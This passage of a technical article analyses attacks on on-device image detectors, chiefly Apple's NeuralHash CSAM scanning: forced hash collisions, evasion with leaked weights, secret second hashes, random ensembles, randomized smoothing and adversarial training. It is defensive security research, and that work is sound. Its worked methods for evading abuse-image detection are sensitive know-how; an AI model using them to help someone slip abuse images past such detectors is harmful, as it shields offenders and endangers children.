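Apple says it also assumed a photo library larger than any real one. Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* points out that the assumed size could be calculated from the threshold, but doesn't do the calculation. The assumed size works out to about six million photos.

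The threshold also works fairly well if NeuralHash produces more false matches than Apple expected. The collisions that Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found among celebrity faces suggest about one false match per 17,000 portraits when checked against a list of 100,000 portraits. Even at that rate, someone with 90,000 portraits would have less than a one in a trillion chance of crossing the threshold through false matches. A portrait studio with half a million could expect about 29 false matches and could well cross it.

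The assumption of independence is weaker. The protocol counts photos, so different photos with the same hash count separately. In a burst of 31 shots of one scene that all have the same hash, if one matches by accident, they all do. The chance of that is about one in a million, which is a million times Apple's target. A calculation that treats every photo as a separate draw leaves out this case, although NeuralHash often gives near-duplicates different hashes, which makes such a burst less likely.

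The calculation doesn't apply to an attacker, as Educated Guesswork points out. In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021) used the extracted weights to alter 10,000 ordinary photos, trying to match each one to the nearest hash on a stand-in list made from 20,580 dog pictures. They got an exact match for 90.81% of the photos. At that rate, 30 forced matches take about 33 attempts, and the attacker can check each result locally before using it. Raising the threshold makes an accidental flag exponentially less likely but increases the attacker's work only in proportion.

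An attacker needs to know only one listed hash, because 30 different pictures altered to match it would count as 30 matches. The phone neither reveals nor confirms which hashes are listed, so an attacker who computes the hash of a known abuse image can't be sure it is on the list. The attacker must also get the altered pictures into the victim's photo library. These obstacles are real, but neither depends on the threshold.

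### Why the second hash has to be secret

The four-pixel hash from the previous section can be extended to show what the second hash adds. It had three bits, computed from a top–bottom comparison *a* and a left–right comparison *b*. The listed picture (0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4) had the hash 110, and an attacker turned the harmless picture (0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) into (0.46, 0.5, 0.5, 0.44), which had the same hash. Now let the server compare the two diagonals:

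$$c = x_1 - x_2 - x_3 + x_4$$

*c* is 0.3 for the listed picture and −0.1 for the forced match. The signs differ, so the server rejects the match. The attacker never considered *c*, because nothing on the phone computes it.

If the formula for *c* leaks, the attacker can include it in the calculation. Raising the first pixel by 0.06 and lowering the other three by 0.06 gives (0.46, 0.44, 0.44, 0.44). Now *a*, *b* and *c* are all 0.02, so the picture still hashes to 110 and also passes the server's check. The attacker had to change four pixels instead of two to fool both checks, but the largest change to any pixel was no greater than for fooling one.

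For this reason, Educated Guesswork argues that the second hash must be secret as well as independent. Keeping it secret is more sensible than trying to keep weights on a phone secret, because users never receive it, and if it does leak, Apple can switch to another without changing anything on users' phones. To switch, though, Apple would need child-safety organisations to help compute a new set of hashes, because it doesn't hold the abuse images.

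Independence is harder to guarantee. A forced match has already passed NeuralHash, so the second check's value depends on the probability that a picture passes the second hash *given* that it matched on the first. Educated Guesswork gives an example of a second hash that would fail, made by applying a cryptographic hash to the NeuralHash output. The resulting codes look nothing like the originals, but any two pictures with the same NeuralHash still have the same code, so the second check would approve every forced match.

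How low the probability has to be depends on how many pictures must pass the second hash before an account goes to a reviewer, which Apple's description doesn't specify. Suppose 1% of forced matches also pass the second hash, independently of one another. If one is enough, a batch of 30 has a 26% chance of sending the account to a reviewer (1 − 0.99^30). If all 30 must pass, the attacker has practically no chance.

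### Evidence on independence

There is little direct evidence on whether forced matches carry over from one image hash to another. *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions* (2020) tested this between "deep" hashes, which use neural networks, and "shallow" ones, which use fixed formulas. Very few forced matches transferred in either direction, and the paper suggests that a secret architecture or secret training data would be an adequate defence. This agrees with the failed attempts by Prokos and colleagues to attack PhotoDNA and PDQ through imitations. In both studies, however, the attacker worked from one substitute at a time. Someone who expects a hidden second check would probably build pictures that fool several different hashes and hope that the hidden one resembles them.

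Much better measurements exist for image classifiers. *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2022) measured how much a small model released to phones helps someone attack the larger model on the server. Across 19 pairs of models, it compared an attacker who could only send pictures to the server model and observe its outputs with one who also had the phone model's weights.

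The table gives their results for a server model called ResNet50, trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. The "carry-over" column covers attackers who send no queries. It divides the accuracy the server model loses on pictures built using the attacker's copy by the accuracy it loses on pictures built using the server model itself. The other columns cover an attack that also sends the server up to 4,000 queries per picture.

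| What the attacker has | Carry-over | Average queries | Pictures that fool the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| No phone model | – | 2,559 | 38% |
| Server model with weights rounded to 8 bits | 1.00 | 12 | 100% |
| Server model with some connections removed | 0.77 | 601 | 88% |
| Same architecture, trained afresh | 0.74 | 650 | 87% |
| MobileNetV2, trained from scratch | 0.35 | 1,841 | 57% |
| NASNet, trained from scratch | 0.31 | 1,952 | 54% |

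A vendor that makes its phone model by compressing the server model has in effect published the server model. Hong and colleagues found that Amazon's SageMaker Edge service produced phone models functionally identical to the server versions, so their attacks succeeded nearly every time with fewer than 20 queries. With Google's AutoML, the phone model was of little use to the attacker. The query attack fooled the server with 20% of pictures, compared with 23% without the phone model. The researchers had to approximate the phone model's gradients, and the cloud service accepted only whole-number pixel values, which rounded away some of their small changes to the pictures. A better-equipped attacker might succeed more often.

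They also looked for what makes two models share weaknesses. Of three measures of similarity, the best predictor was how closely the models' gradients agreed, meaning whether the same changes to a picture move both outputs. Further training of a copied model did little to remove the shared weaknesses. After 200 more passes through the data, a weak one-step attack carried over less well (0.54, down from 0.82), but a stronger attack still carried over almost perfectly.

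Hong and colleagues suggest training the phone model to have gradients unlike the server model's. Their abstract reports that this reduces transfer by up to 90% and raises the number of queries needed by a factor of 10 to 100, while their introduction gives 50% to 80% and a factor of 2 to 10. Either result would be useful, though they acknowledge that neither removes the problem. They also describe a complete solution, which is to build the phone model from different data, with a different architecture and a separate training process. An attacker could have made such a model without the vendor's help, so publishing it gives the attacker no advantage. Hong and colleagues call this solution uninteresting because the vendor has to do everything twice and ends up with a less accurate phone model.

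Doing everything twice is reasonable for a second check. Apple's server hash only had to recognise the same list of pictures, so it could have used an old-fashioned formula instead of a larger NeuralHash. Educated Guesswork's "wild guess" was that Apple had built something similar to NeuralHash that used different features. The table suggests that this would be the wrong choice, since a freshly trained model of the same architecture had more than twice the carry-over of the other designs.

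These figures are too pessimistic for Apple's design for two reasons. First, Hong and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success, but a forced match has to hit one particular target, and attacks of that kind transfer much less often. Second, Apple's servers would not have answered queries, so someone planting forced matches would get no feedback, except perhaps when Apple closed the victim's account. Only the carry-over column applies to such an attacker.

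The best-known and smallest demonstration of a second check came from Roboflow on the day of the first forced match. Roboflow ran the two matching pictures, a dog and a grey, noisy image, through CLIP, a public OpenAI model that relates images to words. Out of 10,000 common English words, the closest to the dog photo was "lycos", followed by "dog", and the closest to the noisy image was "generated". The results clearly distinguished the two pictures, and Roboflow concluded that fooling both networks would be much harder than fooling one.

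But this was one pair of pictures, and nobody had tried to fool CLIP with them. CLIP's weights are public too, so an attacker who knew that Apple used it could attack both networks together, as in the toy example. A day later, Roboflow wrote more cautiously that it was unclear how hard it would be to make a picture that fooled both NeuralHash and Apple's server hash and also looked genuine to a reviewer.

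### Audits and reviewers

Apple wanted outsiders to verify the part of the system on the phone. NeuralHash, the threshold and the matching code were in the operating system, where researchers could inspect them. Apple promised to publish a fingerprint of the encrypted list, which users could compare with the fingerprint on their phones. It also promised that the list would include only hashes that at least two child-safety organisations under different governments had supplied.

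None of this extends to the second hash. Outsiders cannot see it, so they cannot tell whether it is independent of NeuralHash or whether Apple runs it at all. Educated Guesswork raises a further worry about hidden steps on a server. Every phone in the world could carry the same list, including entries that only one government cares about, while Apple's servers used the second hash to select different matches for each country. This would work only if Apple's reviewers cooperated, because their instructions were to confirm that a picture showed child sexual abuse, not merely that it was on a list.

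Apple could have released some evidence without revealing the algorithm. Educated Guesswork suggested publishing statistics on how often the two hashes agree. An auditor could also build a few thousand forced matches against NeuralHash and have Apple run them through the second hash under supervision. If none of 3,000 passed, one could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of forced matches of that kind would pass. This estimate would be useful, but it wouldn't apply to an attacker who had learned how the second hash worked.

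The second hash was there mainly to save reviewers' time. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher in Berkeley, told the news site Motherboard that the worst anyone could do with forced matches was to annoy Apple's staff with garbage until they filtered it out. If someone got 30 forced matches into each of 10,000 accounts, reviewers would have to check 300,000 pictures without a second hash, but only about 300 if the second hash let one in a thousand through.

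Weaver is probably right about pictures of dogs, but reviewers see only low-resolution copies, and they would find a shrunken picture of legal adult pornography much harder to judge. Apple tested NeuralHash on about 500,000 pornographic pictures and found no false matches, but that test covered only accidental matches. If someone altered such pictures to force a match, the second hash would be a more important safeguard than the reviewer.

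Apple never switched the system on, so nobody found out how well it worked. *A (late) Layman's Overview of the Technology Behind Apple's CSAM Detection*, a personal blog post updated as events unfolded, reports that Apple had postponed the launch by early September 2021 and scrapped the plan by 2023. The second hash remained secret throughout. There is no published figure for how many forced matches it rejected, how many genuine ones it lost or how many accounts reached a reviewer.

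### What the second check never sees

The analysis so far concerns forced matches. The second hash does not help against evasion, because it runs only on photos that NeuralHash has already matched. If NeuralHash matches a fraction *d*₁ of the listed pictures that someone uploads, and the second hash confirms a fraction *d*₂ of those, together they catch a fraction *d*₁ × *d*₂. This is never more than *d*₁, and it is zero if evasion has reduced *d*₁ to zero.

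In the previous section's toy hash example, an attacker changed the listed picture to (0.78, 0.52, 0.38, 0.42), which changed its hash from 110 to 111. The diagonal comparison *c* is still 0.3 for this picture, so the server's check would have recognised it. But because the phone's hash didn't match, the voucher stays locked and the server never runs the check.

An attacker who has NeuralHash's weights can almost always evade it. Struppek and colleagues changed the hashes of all 10,000 test photos, taking about five small steps per photo and making no visible difference. The attack still succeeded every time when they required more than half of the bits to change. Mirroring a photo, which doesn't need the weights, changed 29% of the bits on average.

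In *Apple's CSAM detection technology*, a review for Apple, the computer-vision researcher Forsyth (2021) argued that because users never learn what matched, those with abuse images "will not be able to find CSAM images that can safely be uploaded". A copy of NeuralHash removes much of that protection. Someone with a copy still can't see the list of known hashes, but can see whether a change to a picture has changed its hash, and with exact matching a changed hash is very unlikely to be on the list. Forsyth described the rate of missed matches as "moderate" and expected the system to be nearly certain to catch anyone storing many known images, which may well be true of people who don't try to avoid detection.

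The threshold makes evasion even easier, because someone who alters a large collection of photos and fails on 20 of them is still below 30 and goes undetected. Bhowmick and colleagues acknowledge that a modified phone could also hide photos from the protocol and cause an undercount. Anyone could avoid the system entirely by turning off iCloud Photos, so Educated Guesswork concludes that the design assumed nobody would seriously try to evade it.

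A server could catch some of these pictures by running the second hash on every upload. That would mean decrypting every photo, or at least a small copy of it, which Apple had built the protocol to avoid. The cryptography that stops Apple from seeing innocent photos also stops the server from running the second hash on altered abuse images. To catch more of those images, a vendor must give up some of that privacy or make the phone's hash harder to evade. For the second option, *Double Down on Defense* (2026) proposes DualShield, a method for strengthening perceptual hashes already in use without retraining them.

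### Later designs that look things up on encrypted data

Newer systems use homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on encrypted data and produce an encrypted answer without reading either. Apple's Enhanced Visual Search, introduced with iOS 18 in 2024, uses it to identify landmarks in photos. A model on the phone picks out what may be a landmark and turns that part of the picture into a list of numbers. The phone encrypts the list and sends it to Apple, whose servers return similar entries from a database of landmarks. The phone decrypts these candidates and chooses among them.

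The server can't independently check the phone's result, because it has no access to the picture itself. It compares the numbers that the phone's model produced with a larger database than the phone could hold. If someone has altered a photo so that the model describes a garden shed as the Eiffel Tower, the server will look up the Eiffel Tower. It also can't verify that an unmodified phone computed the numbers. The answer goes back to the phone, so Apple can't act on it, but the phone's owner can try one picture after another and see what comes back. None of this matters much for labelling holiday photos, but an abuse detector built this way would give its attacker the feedback that the 2021 protocol was designed to withhold.

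*Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) applies encrypted lookup to a problem where people do have reason to cheat. The system checks whether an image came from an AI generator by comparing its perceptual hash with stored hashes, under homomorphic encryption shared among several parties. Because the stored hashes are encrypted, an attacker has no target for a forced match, but encryption doesn't prevent evasion. To resist evasion, the system relies on adversarial training, which trains the model on inputs altered to fool it. According to the paper, this makes both attacks extremely difficult even for someone with all the weights.

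## Mathematical results: what randomness can protect once the weights are known

Random choice needs no lasting secret, unlike a hidden second check, which loses much of its value once its formula leaks. If a vendor ships ten detectors, publishes how they work and picks one at random for each picture, an attacker who has copied all ten still doesn't know which one will check the next picture. Mathematicians have worked out fairly exactly how much protection this uncertainty gives. It depends on who makes the draw, whether the attacker can try again, and how much the detectors' weak points overlap.

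### The game

The defender moves first, publishing a set of models *f*₁ to *f*ₘ and the probability α of using each. The attacker then picks one alteration δ to an input *x*, within some size limit. Only after that does the system draw a model, which gives the verdict. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, write the attacker's objective as an expected loss over the draw:

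$$\max_{\delta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i \, \mathbf{1}\{f_i(x+\delta) \neq y\}$$

Here *y* is the correct verdict, and the term in braces equals 1 if the model gets it wrong and 0 otherwise. The sum is the total probability of the models that the alteration fools. If ten models are equally likely and one alteration fools seven of them, it succeeds 70% of the time. The system's adversarial risk is the average of this maximum over all inputs.

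Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, contrast this order of play with a game in which the model is hidden and both sides move at once. They tested nine attacks on 181 models and found that attackers using a substitute model did better when the substitute and the target were both defended or both undefended. Hiding whether a model is defended can therefore help the defender. They consider attacks that use the real weights unrealistic against most systems, because companies guard their weights. That assumption is reasonable for models on servers but not for those on phones, where a leak leaves the defender with only the random draw to rely on.

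The random draw helps only if no single alteration fools most of the set. Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) give an exact formula in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*. The risk of a random mix equals the average risk of its members minus a quantity they call the matching penny gap. For one input, the gap is the share of models the attacker could fool using a different alteration for each, minus the largest share that any single alteration fools. If the gap is zero for every input, the vendor would do at least as well to ship its best model alone.

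### Two detectors and a coin toss

The four-pixel detector from the first section can serve as model A, with a second detector, B, alongside it:

$$s_A = 2x_1 - x_2 + 3x_3 - 2x_4 - 0.5, \qquad s_B = 2x_1 - x_2 - 3x_3 + 2x_4 - 0.3$$

Each detector flags any picture it scores above zero. Both give the picture (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7) a score of 0.4. The system tosses a fair coin to decide which detector to use, and the attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.06. The change in the last row of the table exceeds that limit.

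| Change to the four pixels | Score on A | Score on B | Chance of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0% |
| −0.06, +0.06, −0.06, +0.06 | −0.08 | 0.52 | 50% |
| −0.06, +0.06, +0.06, −0.06 | 0.52 | −0.08 | 50% |
| −0.06, +0.06, 0, 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0% |
| −0.14, +0.14, 0, 0 | −0.02 | −0.02 | 100% |

No change within the limit fools both detectors. Their scores add up to 4*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ − 0.8, which is 0.8 for this picture. Changes of 0.06 can lower that sum by at most 0.36, so at least one score stays above zero. If the attacker may change each pixel by more than about 0.133, one alteration can fool both detectors, and choosing between them by coin toss gives no protection.

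Even within the limit, the protection weakens quickly with repeated attempts. If each independent attempt has a one-half chance of success, the chance that at least one of *N* succeeds is 1 − (1/2)^*N*, which is 97% for five attempts. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until their parents give in. A system that judges an altered input correctly with probability *p* does so *N* times in a row with probability *p*^*N*, so a detector that catches an input 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of catching it 100 times in a row. A detector without randomness gives the same answer every time, so the attacker gains nothing by resubmitting the same input.

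Attackers can also gain information by repeating a query. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) proposes a way to disguise the scores that a model returns, and considers a version that picks at random between two disguises. The paper warns that an attacker could submit the same input until both outputs appeared, work out which was which, and use the more informative one to guide the attack.

Whether the attacker can retry depends mostly on where the draw happens. If it happens on the attacker's phone, the attacker can rerun the detector until the picture passes, or modify the app so that it always picks A. Random choice therefore adds almost nothing to a face check that runs on a dishonest loan applicant's phone. If a server makes the draw after receiving the picture, each upload gets one draw, and the server can count uploads and close accounts. But then the server has to see the picture, which Apple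 designed its protocol to avoid.

Random choice on the phone makes more sense when the phone belongs to the victim. If someone sends the same malicious file to a million people and each phone tosses its own coin, the file gets past about half the phones, and the sender can't see or influence the tosses. Expected loss is the right measure for a mass mailing like this, but not for an attacker who needs only one success and can easily retry. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues say their results concern long-run average performance, not this second kind of attacker.

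A vendor might try to stop retries by computing the draw from the picture, so that the same picture always gets the same model. An attacker could work out the draw in advance if it were computed on their phone. If a server computed it with a secret key, they could still get a new draw by changing one pixel slightly. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, assume that the draw is independent of the input, because otherwise an attacker could tamper with the draw.

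### How much overlap a random mix can tolerate

For two models, Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2023 paper settles when a coin toss is worthwhile. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the shares of inputs on which an attacker could fool each model alone. Let *d* be the share on which the attacker could fool either model but no single alteration fools both. If *d* is larger than the difference between *r*₁ and *r*₂, a fair coin toss is the best choice, and its risk is

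$$\frac{r_1 + r_2 - d}{2}$$

Otherwise the vendor should use the better model alone. Suppose attackers can fool one model on 50% of inputs and the other on 60%. If *d* is 20%, the coin toss has a risk of 45%, lower than either model alone. If *d* is 5%, its risk is 52.5%, higher than the better model's. Either a fair coin or the better model alone always does at least as well as a biased coin.

They also prove a limit for larger sets. If the models are ordered from most to least robust and *r*ₖ is the risk of the *k*th model, no choice of odds can bring the overall risk below the smallest value of *r*ₖ/*k*. If attackers can fool each of ten models on every input, random choice can at best cut their success rate to 10% per attempt, and only if no alteration fools two models at once. Even then, at least one of seven independent attempts would succeed more than half the time.

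Real models are unlikely to come near this limit, because attacks transfer between them. Dbouk and Shanbhag write that transfer makes it very difficult for *d* to be large compared with the individual risks. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, described in the previous section, even attacks carried over from a different design kept about a third of their effect. Those attackers built each alteration on one phone model, but someone with the whole set can search for an alteration that fools several models at once, so the true overlap is probably larger.

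### Whether one fixed model can do as well

Theorists have disagreed about whether random choice is needed at all. In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) argued that it is needed. They showed that no fixed attack and fixed classifier can each be the best response to the other. The attacker pushes inputs just across the classifier's boundary, the defender relabels the strip where they land, and this creates a new boundary to attack. They also proved that any fixed classifier does worse than some random mix of itself and the classifier that best responds to its optimal attack. In a small illustrated example, eight attacks succeed against the original classifier. Moving the boundary prevents five of these but allows four new ones, leaving seven. A random mix of the two classifiers lowers the average to 6.5.

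For yes-or-no decisions, however, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues proved that for any random classifier there is a fixed one at least as robust. To see why, compare a coin toss between two detectors with two fixed rules, "flag if either detector flags" and "flag only if both do". Suppose the attacker can alter a bad picture to fool one detector but not both at once. The first rule always catches the altered picture, the second always misses it, and the coin toss misses it half the time. For an innocent picture that the attacker can alter in the same way, the first rule is always wrong, the second is always right, and the coin toss is again wrong half the time. The risk of the coin toss is therefore exactly halfway between the risks of the two rules, so the better rule is at least as robust. The theorem extends this argument to any number of models and to models that add random noise.

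In the toy example, "flag if either" catches the picture whatever the attacker does within the limit, and retries don't help. But the rule makes it easier to force a match, because the attacker has to fool only one detector, and the phone has to run both. With a coin toss, the phone runs only one, which makes random ensembles attractive for phones even where, by the theorem, a fixed combination would be at least as robust.

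The two results can both be right because they assume different attackers. In Pinot and colleagues' game, the attacker incurs a penalty for each input they alter or for the size of the alterations. In Gnecco Heredia and colleagues' game, there is no penalty. Suppose the penalty for each attempt is a fifth of the value of a success. An attack with a 50% chance against the coin toss is then worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Against either fixed rule, the attacker leaves alone the inputs that the rule protects and gains 0.8 on the others, which averages 0.4 if bad and innocent pictures are equally common and equally exposed. The coin toss is now better than both rules because the attacker incurs the penalty even when an attack fails. The penalty assumption fits a server that closes accounts after a failed attempt much better than it fits a detector on the attacker's own phone.

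Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give another reason for the conflict. Several theorems in favour of fixed classifiers assume that the defender can choose any classifier, but an engineer can choose only from those that a particular kind of network can learn. When the choice is limited in this way, picking at random between classifiers can have a lower risk than using any single classifier in the set. In one of their examples, every straight-line boundary has a risk of at least a third, but a coin toss between two such boundaries lowers it to a quarter.

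The theorem for yes-or-no decisions also fails when there are more than two answers. Suppose a classifier labels pictures of cats, dogs and foxes, and an attacker can turn pictures of any two of these animals into the same in-between picture. Any label a fixed classifier gives that picture is wrong for at least one of the two animals, so it can protect at most one of the three animals, and its risk is at least two thirds. A classifier that picks at random between the two possible animals has a risk of one half. In *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025) constructed several cases in which randomness significantly reduces the best achievable risk, and identified three conditions that the data must meet for this to happen. This exception doesn't apply to an abuse detector that only decides whether to flag, but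 it might help a face recogniser.

Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) proved in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* that if both sides may randomize, the game has the same value whichever side commits first, so the defender loses nothing by publishing the best mix of models in advance. This is the strongest theoretical argument that a system could survive a complete leak, but it doesn't show that the value is any good for the defender. If the available models share most of their weak points, even the best mix will be poor.

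### Why standard attacks overstate the robustness of random ensembles

Researchers usually test a random ensemble by following the gradient of the average loss over all its models. The attacker's objective is to fool the largest possible share of the models, but an alteration can also raise the average loss by bringing a model closer to a mistake without causing one.

In the toy example, the gradients of A and B point in opposite directions on the third and fourth pixels, so they cancel. An attack that starts from the unaltered picture therefore changes only the first two pixels (fourth row of the table). Both scores drop to 0.22, but neither detector makes a mistake. The tester wrongly concludes that the ensemble resists every attack of this size, when attacking either detector alone succeeds half the time.

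Dbouk and Shanbhag proved in 2022 that, for linear models, this kind of attack is equivalent to attacking an averaged classifier that may not be in the ensemble. A random starting point would break the tie in the toy example, but in general the attack might still miss a successful alteration that exists. Training methods that make the models' gradients point in different directions can make this worse, so an ensemble may look more robust only because the test has become less effective.

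Their own attack takes the models one at a time, starting with the one most likely to be selected. At each step it adjusts the alteration to fool the next model, and keeps the adjustment only if the ensemble's average accuracy doesn't rise. Against the ensemble that Pinot and colleagues built, it eliminated the reported advantage over a single adversarially trained model.

The 2023 theorem helps explain this failure. Pinot and colleagues trained the second model only on attacks against the first, which left it open to attack on practically every input. The two models' risks therefore differed greatly, and a coin toss between them helps only if *d* is larger than the difference. They also used odds of 80 to 20, which can't be the only best choice for two models.

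### Randomized smoothing

In randomized smoothing, the system judges many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier and add independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation σ to every input number. The smoothed classifier's answer is the one that the original classifier gives most often under this noise. If the original gives that answer with probability *p*, and *p* is above one half, then no change to the input shorter than

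$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the smoothed answer. Length is again the square root of the summed squared changes, and Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a fraction *p* of a bell curve lies. With σ = 0.25 and *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 2.33 and *R* is about 0.58.

The proof looks for the worst possible classifier. Altering the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Of all classifiers that give the right answer on 99% of the original cloud, the one that suffers most from the move has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with its errors on the side that the cloud is moving towards. On the moved cloud, it gives the right answer with probability

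$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

For a change of length 0.25, this is 91%. It falls to 63% at 0.5 and to 47% at 0.6, where the result of the vote can change. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from *p* and σ alone.

This guarantee survives publication of the weights because the proof covers every classifier and every alteration of the given length. An attacker with the weights knows which classifier they face and can work out which alteration would hurt it most, but the proof covers that combination too. The smoothed classifier is itself deterministic, since its answer is the winner of a vote over all possible noise. The protection comes from averaging, and unpredictability matters only because a real system has to estimate the vote from a limited number of noisy copies.

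If the phone always used the same few noise patterns, an attacker who had copied them could look for an alteration that defeats those patterns. According to *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024), a system can fix its noise in advance and keep nearly the same robustness if it uses enough patterns. The number needed grows only logarithmically with the number of attacks the system must withstand. Lucas and colleagues found in tests that fixed noise was about as robust as fresh noise once the vote included around five copies, and they advise designers to avoid randomness where possible.

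The certificate also works against forced matches. Suppose the detector classifies 99% of a bad picture's noisy copies as bad, and 1% of an innocent picture's. A majority vote protects both pictures within a radius of 0.58. If the system instead flags a picture when the detector classifies at least 10% of its copies as bad, the radius grows to 0.90 against evasion but shrinks to 0.26 against forced matches. Moving the threshold doesn't change the sum of the two radii, so a vendor can choose which mistake to guard against but can't increase the total protection.

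### What the certificate leaves out

Within a radius of 0.58, an attacker can change one colour value of one pixel by more than half its range, or 100 values by about 15 steps out of 255 each. If the change is spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image, each value can move by less than half a step. On the same pixel scale, a certificate of 0.58 would rule out the first section's gradient attacks of length 0.01 on phone models, but not those of length 1.0.

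Certifying larger changes takes more noise, which also hides the picture's content from the classifier. These are Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet, using the best noise level they tried for each radius:

| Radius | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct and certified | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

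The theorem measures changes pixel by pixel, which poorly suits many common edits to pictures. Rotating a photo or shifting it slightly leaves it looking almost the same but can alter many pixel values, so the total change is usually far beyond the radius. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, name rotation and shifting among the attacks that standard certificates are unlikely to cover. Researchers have extended smoothing to other kinds of change. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026), for instance, certifies inputs with both discrete and continuous parts. A vendor still has to specify in advance which changes to cover.

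Cullen and colleagues also object that people misread certificates. A certificate guarantees that small changes to an input won't alter the model's answer, but not that the answer is right or that nobody has already altered the input. If an attacker changes an abuse image enough to get it past the detector, the altered image may itself be certified as harmless. A phone therefore can't use certificates to recognise attacks. A developer can still use them before release, on a test set with known answers, to measure the share of abuse images that the model will catch whatever change an attacker makes within the certified radius.

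Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates help attackers by showing where not to search, and recommend restricting access to them. This is impossible with an on-device model because anyone with the weights can compute the certificates.

An attacker may only need to make Cohen and colleagues' procedure abstain, which it does when the vote is too close to call. An alteration slightly shorter than *R* can cause this. If the detector lets such pictures through, an attacker can evade it by causing an abstention. If it flags them, forced matches become easier and accidental flags more common. With 100 copies, the procedure abstained on 12% of ordinary ImageNet pictures.

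### The cost on a phone

Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each ImageNet picture, which took 110 seconds on a desktop graphics card. Answering without a certificate took 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. The number of copies limits the radius, because a small number of identical answers isn't enough to prove that *p* is close to 1. If all 100 copies agree, one can be 99.9% confident only that *p* is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.38 at σ = 0.25. To establish that *p* is at least 0.99, which gives the radius of 0.58, at least 688 copies would all have to agree.

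A developer can do the certifying once, on a desktop machine, but the phone has to run the vote for every input. MobileNetV1, a small network designed for phones, needs 312 million arithmetic operations per picture in Dbouk and Shanbhag's tests, so a vote of 100 copies needs 31 billion. If one pass took a phone 10 milliseconds, the vote would take a second. That may be acceptable for a photo being uploaded to online storage, which can wait until the phone is charging. Live video at 30 frames a second would need 3,000 passes a second, so a video detector has to get its robustness from training. The developer does most of the computation for that, and the phone can still check each frame in a single pass.

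## Laboratory tests of adversarial training for small models

Adversarial training prepares a network for attack by training it on pictures altered to fool it. The developer makes these pictures using the network's own weights, so the network is trained against an attacker who has those weights, as one would after a leak. The finished network is the same size as an ordinary one and runs as fast. But it loses some accuracy on unaltered pictures, and small networks gain less robustness than large ones.

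### The min-max problem

The developer looks for the weights θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here *x* is a picture, *y* is the correct answer, and *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed alteration δ can cause. For the outer minimum, the developer adjusts the weights to make that loss as small as possible on average over the training pictures.

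The budget ε is the most that the attacker may change any single colour value. Researchers write it as a fraction of 255 because image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 allows every value to change by up to eight steps at once, about 3% of the range. On a colour photo 224 pixels square, the largest such change has a Euclidean length of about 12, far more than the radius of 0.58 in the previous section's example of randomized smoothing. Adversarial training deals with much larger changes than smoothing can certify, but usually without a proof that the model will resist them.

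Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Developers approximate it with projected gradient descent:

1. Start from the picture plus a little random noise.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value.
3. Move each value by a small step η in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that is now more than ε from the original or outside the valid range.
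5. Repeat from step 2.

In symbols, with Π standing for the pull-back in step 4, each round computes

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x^k + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big)$$

The developer then makes an ordinary training update on the altered pictures. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a typical set-up with a budget of 8/255, steps of 2/255, and ten rounds in training.

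The four-pixel detector from the first section shows how adversarial training changes the weights. Its original weights were (2, −1, 3, −2), so changing each pixel by up to ε could move the score by up to 8ε. It gave the bad picture (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7) a score of 0.4 and the innocent picture (0.4, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6) a score of −0.2. With a gap of 0.6, even the best threshold fails once ε exceeds 0.0375. Adversarial training favours weights that separate the two pictures while keeping the total size of the weights small. The best choice is to ignore three of the pixels and flag any picture whose first pixel is above 0.5. The gap shrinks to 0.2, but the attacker can now move the score only by ε, so the detector withstands any ε below 0.1.

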